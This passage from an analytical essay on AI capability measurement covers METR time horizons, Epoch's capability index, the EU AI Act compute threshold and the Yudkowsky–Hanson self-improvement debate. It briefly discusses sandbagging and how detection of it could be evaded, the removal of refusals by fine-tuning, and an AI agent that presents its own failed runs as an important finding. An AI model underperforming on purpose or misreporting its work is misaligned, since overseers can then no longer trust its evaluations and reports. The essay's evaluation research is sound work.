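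The field of work makes an even larger difference. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

In some fields, human time predicts little about whether AI will succeed. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a model's success and the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes. Kwa wrote that the reason was still unclear. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents operate ordinary computer programs, found that tasks expected to be hard for people were usually hard for agents too (76%), but that tasks expected to be easy for people were also often hard for agents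 (44%).

Anyone who states a time horizon therefore has to say which tasks it covers. "This model has a horizon of twelve hours" is incomplete, like a claim about optimization power without a baseline. The claim that GPT-5 could do two-hour tasks would have misled anybody who wanted it to book a flight by clicking through a website.

Kwa also warned against using the horizon to decide what work to hand over to an AI. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double how much work AI takes over. The AI may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each one takes up more of a person's time. Measuring how much faster research becomes requires recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. METR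 tried to estimate the speedup directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws a harsher conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. Naam compared the length of real research tasks that models completed with 80% success inside each company to the length that METR's trend would suggest for the same models. The suggested lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of early September, Naam's extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while his ratios for that date imply only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

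The comparison is less direct than the title suggests, because METR had published no horizons for most of these models and Naam estimated them from a score that combines many benchmarks. Naam also discusses the objections that this score may be a poor basis for the estimates and that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. A few impossible tasks can greatly distort an 80% horizon, for the same reason that they make a 99% horizon unusable.

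Still, the gap is so large that these problems would have to be severe to explain all of it. Most of the rest fits METR's own caveats that real research tasks are messy, depend on knowledge of earlier work and often can't be checked automatically. The data are strong evidence against reading the chart as a forecast of ordinary work, but much weaker evidence against METR's claim, which is about self-contained software tasks.

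Naam's more worrying finding for forecasters is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If the two horizons differed only by a constant factor, they would grow at the same rate, and the chart could still show how quickly AI is improving at real work. Four months of data from one company are too little to settle whether the growth rates differ, but the companies can keep publishing the figures.

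### How the choice of curve changes the result

The horizon is an estimate that depends on the curve fitted to the results as well as on the results themselves. Alexander Barry showed this for METR in March 2026 by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The reason is that the curve has only two adjustable numbers. When a model unexpectedly fails some very easy tasks, the curve can accommodate the failures only by becoming shallower, and a shallow curve stays higher for long tasks. Without those failures the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner. (The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.)

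Barry tried several other reasonable curves, and the highest 50% horizon they gave for Opus 4.6 was about one and a half times the lowest. The choice of tasks affected the estimate more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done extremely well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks. Barry suspected that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

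Estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. By Barry's estimate, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. Because the estimates are so noisy, the tasks listed as the longest will include many whose length METR has overestimated. This probably exaggerates the horizons of the best models. When Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, the horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%.

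In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried these errors through the whole analysis. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The two results differ because using faster workers would shorten every model's horizon by the same factor. If the people METR hired had all been 2.3 times as fast, every task would count as 2.3 times shorter, and Opus 4.6's horizon would drop from 12 hours to about 5. Earlier models' horizons would also be 2.3 times shorter, so the number of months per doubling would stay the same.

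We can therefore trust the rate of growth more than any single horizon, as long as the errors are similar for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler pointed out that the errors might differ if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

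METR also leaves out failed human attempts, although a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than six hours. Including such attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa defended the omission, saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Most of Barry's alternatives instead lowered recent horizons, so the known errors don't all bias the estimates in the same direction.

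### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

All these checks rely on METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. To test it, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs solved it, much as examiners can tell how hard a question is from which students get it right. They then compared difficulty with human time, using a curve that could bend to fit the data.

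The flexible curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. On tasks it hadn't been fitted to, the curve also predicted results better than METR's method did, by all twelve of the measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

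Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute the exponential growth, and their analysis supports METR's chart. Besides horizons, it gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore track the ability of AIs very well, including the gaps between them, while its conversion of ability into hours of human work is slightly wrong.

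Nguyen and Fithian assumed that the tasks represent real software work and that human time means the same thing for all of them. Naam questions these assumptions, and so does METR in its own notes. The good fit therefore shows that the chart measures something consistently, but not how far that something extends beyond METR's tasks.

### "Twice as capable"

We can use these results to explain what it means for the horizon to double, for example from the earlier model's 8 hours to 16 hours in a successor with an equally steep curve.

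| Human time for the task | Success with an 8-hour horizon | Success with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 86% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 61% |
| 32 hours | 28% | 39% |

The successor fails less often at every task length, but nothing in the table has doubled. The size of the improvement depends on the task. For someone who only needs one-hour tasks done, the success rate rises by six percentage points.

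A doubling in task length can also reflect different amounts of progress. A doubling from 4 to 8 minutes lies in the flat region and may reflect hardly any improvement, while one from 4 to 8 hours reflects a real improvement. The 228 tasks provide no data beyond about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue, so a doubling from 40 to 80 hours could reflect a small improvement or a very large one.

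The claim that one model has twice the time horizon of another is clear and can be tested on tasks like METR's. The chart doesn't show that the model is "twice as capable" in any broader sense, because that phrase has no agreed broader meaning and there is no scale for converting a ratio of hours into a ratio of ability.

Forecasts face a similar difficulty. Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. The models described the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. Some researchers argue that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit to its horizon. In one forecasting model, changing a single assumption about how much each doubling speeds up the next could move the arrival of AI that automates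 programming from 2028 to 2050. Kwa noted that there is little data to base that assumption on.

### A forecast that failed within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth looked faster. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40.

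Opus 4.6 then reached a horizon of about 12 hours. Because the margin of error was huge, Cotra looked at the tasks behind the estimate rather than taking the exact number literally. The test contained 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks by December. On 5 March, seven weeks after the original forecast, she published the correction and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

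If the time horizon of the November models was about a working week, it had reached the top of her January range, and her median was much too low. The new guess has yet to be tested. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 12 hours in early February would become 96 hours at the end of December.

Cotra predicted a range for the time horizon AI would reach in 2026, so one model, Opus 4.6, was enough to show that she had underestimated the pace. It also showed the direction and rough size of her error, which let her correct the forecast. If she had predicted only that AI would become "much more capable", Opus 4.6 would have confirmed the prediction, and so would a model half as good. The error in her 2020 forecast took far longer to find because that forecast depended on an event that may be decades away.

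Cotra doubts, however, that the measure will stay meaningful much beyond 100 hours. A one-hour task such as finding a fault in a program is hard to divide, because each step depends on the one before. But several people can work on separate parts of a month-long project, such as building an online shop, and the project may even benefit from a written plan that divides it up. Perhaps most month-long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, just as a test of 100 simple sums is a collection of 100 thirty-second tasks.

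If large projects can be split into shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Its time horizon would rise sharply even though its ability on any single task had barely changed. Cotra expects that this probably won't work completely, because people on a project need some understanding of the whole. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But AIs are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed plans and records than human teams do, so the approach may work for many software projects.

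One of her colleagues at METR has suggested measuring the difficulty of long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one programmer a year but that twenty could finish in a month would then count as a one-month task. A mathematical proof that takes a year no matter how many people work on it would still count as a one-year task.

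## General capability as a single score and as a legal category

METR's time horizon covers mostly software tasks, but people who discuss AI risk often want to know how capable a model is in general. Researchers have tried to express general capability as a single score calculated from dozens of tests, and the European Union has made it a legal category. Both depend on what it means for a model to have a capability.

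### Being able to do something and tending to do it

Suppose a language model refuses direct requests for a phishing email but writes a convincing one when the request is reworded. The model had the capability all along but little tendency to use it.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Trying here does not require intention. In practice, evaluators get a model to try by giving it clear instructions, examples and tools, or by training it a little further on the task.

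The word "reliably" rules out luck, so a model that guessed a password once doesn't count as able to guess passwords. The condition "if it tried" explains why failing a test is weaker evidence of inability than passing is of ability. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the instructions confused it, or because it deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Evaluators also have to limit how much help they give the model. A model that copies a finished contract from its prompt hasn't shown that it can negotiate one. Almost any model could learn a new skill with enough further training, but it would be odd to say that the original model already had that skill. GPT-6 Astra's very different scores in the two ARC-AGI-3 setups showed that test conditions can matter as much as the model.

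Philosophers have an old objection to defining abilities by what would happen if somebody tried. A person terrified of spiders might easily pick one up if they tried, but fear stops them from ever trying, so it is unclear whether they are able to do it. It is similarly unclear whether a model is able to do a task when no prompt can overcome its refusals.

For AI risk, whether a model that refuses to write phishing emails should count as capable of writing them depends on who has access to it. If a company offers the model only through its website, it may be fair to say that users can't get phishing emails from it. If anyone can download the model, criminals can train it to stop refusing, so it is safer to assume that it has the capability. The risk of accidents depends on what a model tends to do in ordinary use, which a test designed to draw out its best performance doesn't measure.

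### How 41 benchmarks become one number

Researchers keep replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones, so old and new models often have raw scores from different tests, which can't be compared. Schools use a statistical method called item response theory to solve a similar problem when students sit different exams.

Epoch AI applies this method to AI models in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Each model gets a capability C, which is its ECI. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

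expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. METR fits the same S-shaped curve to its tasks, but it measures difficulty by how long the tasks take humans, while Epoch estimates difficulty from the scores.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty, 145.4.

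| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own difficulty better than WeirdML does, but it gives little information about models outside that narrow range.

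A hypothetical case shows how the method compares models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard test, and both scored 50%. A third model took both tests, scoring 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula places the third model 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 20 points more difficult, and the new model is 20 points more capable than the old one. The formula also predicts that the new model would score about 88% on the easy test, which somebody could check by giving it that test.

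In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance, and the scores don't fit together so neatly. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, looking for values that make the whole set of observed scores probable. It uses only the scores, not a model's size, developer or release date. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability.

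In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) explains Epoch AI's move to a method that gives better-justified margins of error. The margins are wide compared with the gaps between leading models. In April 2026, Epoch gave GPT-5.5 Pro an ECI score of 161.7, with a range from 159.0 to 164.9. In June it gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, which is within that range.

### What a point on the scale means

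Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale. The zero is arbitrary on both scales, so a model that scores 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch's *FAQ* adds that the scale has no maximum and that Epoch may revisit the two fixed points.

A difference in points can be interpreted only through the formula. It predicts that when benchmark scores are near 50%, a model with a two-point lead will score about 4 percentage points higher on WeirdML and about 10 higher on ARC-AGI.

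Benchmark results can't show whether equal differences in ECI represent equal progress. Suppose somebody replaced every capability score C with 2^(C/20), transformed the difficulties the same way, and changed the formula to match. The new index would predict the same test scores and rank the models in the same order, but GPT-5 would have twice the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and steady growth on the old scale would become exponential growth on the new one. The shape of the curve on a chart of ECI over time therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

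The index is still useful for questions that don't depend on that choice, such as which models are ahead or whether progress on that scale sped up after a certain date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, uses it to forecast scores, estimate how fast algorithms improve and look for sudden accelerations. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers collaborated on it. Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt" and wants better ways to ensure that scores from different sources are comparable.

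METR also has an index, which Kinniment and colleagues call the MCI in their November 2026 update and model separately from the time horizon. The update concerns capabilities that could speed up AI research, so its purpose is narrower than that of the ECI, which is meant to cover general capability. A model could improve a great deal at research engineering without rising as much on an index that also includes other fields. An index, like Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, doesn't have to express ability in hours of human work.

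### Whether the number measures one ability

The ECI's formula gives each model a single capability value, so fitting it always produces one number per model, however many separate abilities the models have. To find out whether a single ability is enough to explain the scores, researchers have to look at how scores on different tests vary together.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor called *g*. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a similar general factor in the scores of hundreds of language models. Burnell and colleagues had found three factors in 2023, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

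But tests can share a factor without measuring the same ability. If we tested children aged five to fifteen on vocabulary, long division and running, the scores would rise together because older children do better at all three, even though these are different skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that model size affects language models' scores in the same way. Large models do better on nearly everything, so a statistical method that doesn't account for size may find a "general capability" that mostly reflects model size.

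The thesis tests this with a "structured capabilities model", in which a model's size influences its capabilities, and these influence its scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of language models, the structured model explained the data more simply than the usual factor methods, and the dominant factor that seemed to represent size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks not used to fit it better than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training.

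The general factor can still be useful despite this result. If bigger models are better at almost everything, a single number will predict a lot about a model, whatever causes the pattern. It should work best for comparing very different models and worst for comparing the most capable ones. Similarly, height helps predict who in a town is good at basketball, but it is much less useful for comparing professional players, who are nearly all tall.

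The leading models fit this expectation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On Epoch's separate index for software engineering, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Which model is "more capable" therefore depends on whether the buyer needs it for software engineering.

A single score works even less well for highly specialized models. Epoch warns in its FAQ that such a model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A model that excelled at designing viruses and was mediocre at everything else would alarm somebody worried about biological weapons, but its overall score would not show why.

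A single number doesn't capture safety either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of statistics to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. An average of the three could give the same score to a truthful model that refuses too little and an untruthful one that refuses almost everything.

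The study also found that the method could detect simple forms of sandbagging. This is possible in principle because a model that fails on purpose may miss easy questions while answering harder ones correctly, which rarely happens with real inability. A model that could predict which questions were hard could avoid this pattern, so the method can't rule out sandbagging.

Examining individual questions can reveal problems in the tests as well as in the models. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, allows for several abilities at once and checks which of them each question in a benchmark measures. For instance, a test labelled as mathematics might depend largely on reading long instructions.

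### What it takes to support a claim about capability

Even a perfect statistical fit can't show that a factor is correctly named "reasoning" or "general capability". Freiesleben argues that researchers should set out how a capability relates to others before they design a benchmark for it. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities, such as reasoning and working memory, are in the middle, and a general factor is at the top.

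In this scheme, a benchmark made up only of number sequences can't measure reasoning, because reasoning also includes logical deduction and planning. To properly test whether a model reasons well, researchers would have to cover all these tasks, then check whether the results relate to those for memory and other capabilities as the theory predicts. This would be hard to do with people, who get tired and have limited time, but researchers can give a language model as many tests as they can pay for.

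The proposal is philosophical. Freiesleben hasn't tested whether the human scheme fits language models, and he accepts that it may not. If reasoning turned out to be unrelated to memory in AI systems, researchers would have to revise the network.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) offers an approach that requires less theory. It treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. A researcher states the conclusion, lists the assumptions needed to reach it from the score, collects evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

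The narrowest conclusion from a test score is that the model will do about as well on new questions of the same kind. This is justified if the developer didn't train on the test questions and they are a large enough random sample of their kind, though weaker conditions sometimes suffice. To conclude that a model is good at image classification in general, rather than on one collection of photographs, one also needs evidence from other collections and an argument that the original collection represents the task.

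Anyone can apply this procedure without settling what capabilities are. Its weakness is that it can validate many small conclusions without showing whether they concern the same thing, which Freiesleben's network is meant to show. The narrower procedure is probably more useful for choosing a model or judging a risk, because such decisions usually depend on one specific conclusion.

### Equal scores, unequal work

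Epoch has tested one such conclusion, that models with equal scores on its index will be equally good at Epoch's own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that its employees do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Graders scored the models against a list of requirements that they would also apply to a human employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

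In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both met 65% of the requirements. An employee would still have had to find and correct the mistakes in every task, so this didn't mean that the models could do 65% of the work. The requirements they met may also have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

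In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but Fable averaged 82% and Astra again averaged 65%.

Under the ECI's formula, the gap between 65% and 82% would be about 4 ECI points if Epoch's tasks were a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI. With WeirdML's slope, it would be about 11 points, nearly as much as the progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. The index's margin of error could partly explain a gap of 4 points, but it could not plausibly do so for 11.

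The study counts against a common use of the index, which is choosing between leading models for a job that isn't among the benchmarks. It doesn't refute the index itself, which estimates average performance and allows for differences on particular tests. The evidence comes from one organization with a small range of tasks, and another employer might find that Astra did better. Even then, the equal ECI scores would not have shown a difference that mattered to that employer.

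A high rank also doesn't show whether a model is good enough to work alone, because the index compares models with each other. Epoch's graders compared them with a fixed human standard, but before the October report Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will understate how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over.

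### "High-impact capabilities" in EU law

Lawmakers need a rule for deciding in advance which developers have extra duties, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 bases that rule on capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

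The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition doesn't specify which capabilities count or how to compare them, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a model qualifies. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

Legislators had good reasons to prefer training computation as a proxy for capability. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, when there is no model to test. They can make a model do badly on a benchmark, but they can't easily hide the size of a huge training run, because it leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity bills. Larger training runs had also generally produced more capable models. The Act's preamble describes training computation as only an approximation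 of capability.

The threshold's biggest weakness is that it stays fixed while algorithms improve. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency has continued, a developer in late 2026 needs about 7 × 10^23 operations to match a model that took 10^25 when the Act came into force in August 2024. The new model would fall far below the threshold but have the same abilities that worried lawmakers.

The threshold also excludes computation that a model uses after training, such as the extra reasoning that raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1. A small model can also learn from the answers of a much larger one. The Act partly addresses this by including the computation used to generate synthetic training data in the total.

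The presumption can also be wrong in the other direction. The largest training runs of 2026 probably use around 2 × 10^26 operations, 20 times the threshold of 10^25. A model just above the threshold may be far less advanced than the leading models, so it would meet the presumption without meeting the definition.

The Act has ways to correct both errors. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and how many businesses use it. The threshold therefore determines which providers must report their models, but evidence about capability can still change how a model is classified. For models below the threshold, this works only if somebody examines them, because their providers have no duty to report them.

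The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how to count the computation used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A criminal or a careless company could remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that. A rule based on computation would miss this change, which affects what the model tends to do rather than what it is capable of.

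Replacing the threshold with a score such as the ECI would solve some of these problems and create others. The score would reflect improvements in algorithms, but regulators would learn it only after training. Developers would have a reason to make their models score low on purpose, and a specialist model could still escape regulation. Perrier argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurements and scales people choose. Here, a different choice would also change which companies have legal duties.

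The Commission may adjust the threshold as technology changes, but the Act's wording gives reasons both to lower it and to raise it. As algorithms improve, the threshold would have to fall for the law to keep covering models as capable as those of 2024. But the definition refers to the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. The Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI and left the figure of 10^25 unchanged. To choose a new figure, the Commission would have to decide whether the law should cover models above a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models at any given time.

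## Recursive self-improvement, from the 2008 debate to measurements in 2026

A government can keep adjusting a legal threshold if AI improves at a fairly steady pace, but this gets much harder if AI speeds up its own development. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. In 2008 people could argue about this only in the abstract. By November 2026 METR had estimated how much faster progress had become inside one leading AI company, and how much of that speedup AI had caused.

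### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", or "AI go FOOM" for short. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" meant that a single AI would outpace the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky's argument started from optimization, in much the same sense as the measure in bits. He said that evolution had optimized brains and brains had optimized technology, but technology had not redesigned brains. If an AI could improve its own design, each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. He called this the "sharpest break-with-the-past" in his scenario. He thought the process would most likely either fizzle out or accelerate rapidly, since a moderate pace would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

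Hanson also expected machine intelligence to bring very fast growth, but spread across an economy of many AIs and owners who learn from and trade with each other. He objected mainly to Yudkowsky's method. He thought forecasts should use abstractions that have already worked on other cases, and that economists had such abstractions for a sudden speedup caused by "an expanded growth feedback channel", which had "been vetted over decades by thousands of researchers."

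Hanson had grouped self-improving AI with the arrival of human brains, farming and industry. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that the real problem was choosing the abstraction, and that using one word for all four was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there."

Yudkowsky illustrated the alternative with Socrates, who died from drinking hemlock. Someone who has seen hemlock kill other people can predict his death by grouping him with them. A chemist who has never seen a case can also predict it, from how the poison disrupts the junctions between nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky wanted to reason about AI as the chemist does. He added that even choosing a comparison group depends on a theory of what causes what.

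He was right that the choice of group can decide the answer. But the chemist's prediction is convincing only because chemists have tested their knowledge on many other molecules, and Hanson was asking for that kind of record. One commenter also noted that "optimization process" was as broad a category as the one Yudkowsky disliked.

Hanson later clarified that abstractions can be tested to different degrees, and that one with a short record can still support a forecast, though a less confident one. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later essay, he listed several ways to test them. One can collect examples and check whether an abstraction's claims hold for them, or start from patterns in the examples and see which abstractions fit. If an abstraction implies a symmetry, one can check whether the examples show it. If one abstraction is a special case of another, or two related ones apply to the same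 thing, one can compare their conclusions. Hanson thought there was no general recipe for this, and said his main criticism of AI risk discussions was that they lacked such testing.

We could test "recursion" in this way by looking at products that already help people make better versions of the same product. Hanson compared self-improving AI with the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools partly to help itself build better ones. The tools spread to everyone else, and the team didn't pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He could reasonably say that humans did all the thinking in Engelbart's team, so the loop of self-improvement never closed. But if only a fully closed loop counts, no earlier case can test the claim.

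A reader of *Vet Abstractions* raised a problem for Hanson's side too. Physicians before the 20th century had respected communities of scholars and long-established concepts, but they got most things wrong. A closer connection to experiments fixed medicine. By that standard, growth economics has an advantage because it has data, but in 2008 none of that data came from machines that did research.

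### Curves that evidence could rule out

In the 2013 report that drew on the size of our ancestors' brains, Yudkowsky also tried to make the claim falsifiable. He asked what return a mind gets from investing its thinking in producing better minds. He proposed that each side of the debate write down a return-on-investment curve and say which curves it believes history has already ruled out. The history of computer chips or chess programs could then be evidence against either side's curve.

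A very simple curve of this kind is

improvement per month = c × A^r

Here A is AI capability, c is a constant, and r describes the returns. When capability doubles, the improvement per month is multiplied by 2^r. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the length of later doublings depends on r as follows.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
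| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Capability becomes infinite after 41 months |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last curve must stop holding at some point, but that point might be far beyond human ability. All three curves produce the same first doubling, so someone who had seen only that doubling could not tell them apart. Yudkowsky's "fizzle" corresponds to r below 1, and his "FOOM" to r above 1.

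The proposal ran into two difficulties. First, in the historical data, human researchers made the improvements, and their brains stayed the same while chips got faster. The data therefore give little direct evidence about what happens when the researchers improve too. Second, A has no agreed unit, and rescaling an index such as Epoch's would change r, so two people could accept the same test results and still disagree about which curve fits them.

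### Scoring the debate in 2023

Fifteen years after the debate began, a reviewer compared how well Yudkowsky and Hanson had predicted what happened. To avoid cherry-picking, the reviewer took predictions from a single document of about 700 pages, which contained the 2008 posts, a 2011 in-person debate and later summaries. The reviewer kept the predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared and asked whether each outcome would have been more surprising to someone who held Yudkowsky's view or Hanson's.

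| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI programs arrive before computer copies of scanned brains? | Probably | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Would AIs find it easy to share what they had learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one AI carry over to others? | No | Yes | Hanson |
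| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Could AI do without the knowledge humans had accumulated? | Largely | No | Unclear |

Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation used in large training runs doubled every six months, and gains in performance nearly always depended on it. On the role of human knowledge, Yudkowsky could point to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned superhuman Go without studying any human games, while Hanson could point to language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

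The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though the result could range from a tie to a clear win for Hanson depending on how one weights the topics. The reviewer also found that Hanson's policy of relying on proven abstractions had held up well, since economic theory had led him to expect that AI designs would become more alike and that developers would benefit from each other's advances.

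Several readers disagreed with the scoring. Two would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Developers can combine two networks by averaging their parameters, but usually only if the networks shared the early part of their training. On computing power, one reader thought that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. Another noted that running a finished model takes far less computation than training it, so Yudkowsky's guess about desktops was less wrong than it looked.

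If people still disagree about what a prediction meant after the events it concerned, it was probably too vague to test. One reader compared some forecasters to astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that people will later interpret as correct. Yudkowsky later said he had argued in the debate that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", which would suggest that general systems work, but the reviewer searched the document and couldn't find the passage.

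The scores also concern side issues. Easy sharing makes it less likely that one AI gets far ahead of the others, and a need for huge numbers of chips makes a takeoff slower and more visible. But in 2023 nobody could score the central claim, because AI did too little AI research.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Three years later, METR could observe part of the loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the eleven weeks METR staff spent examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI.

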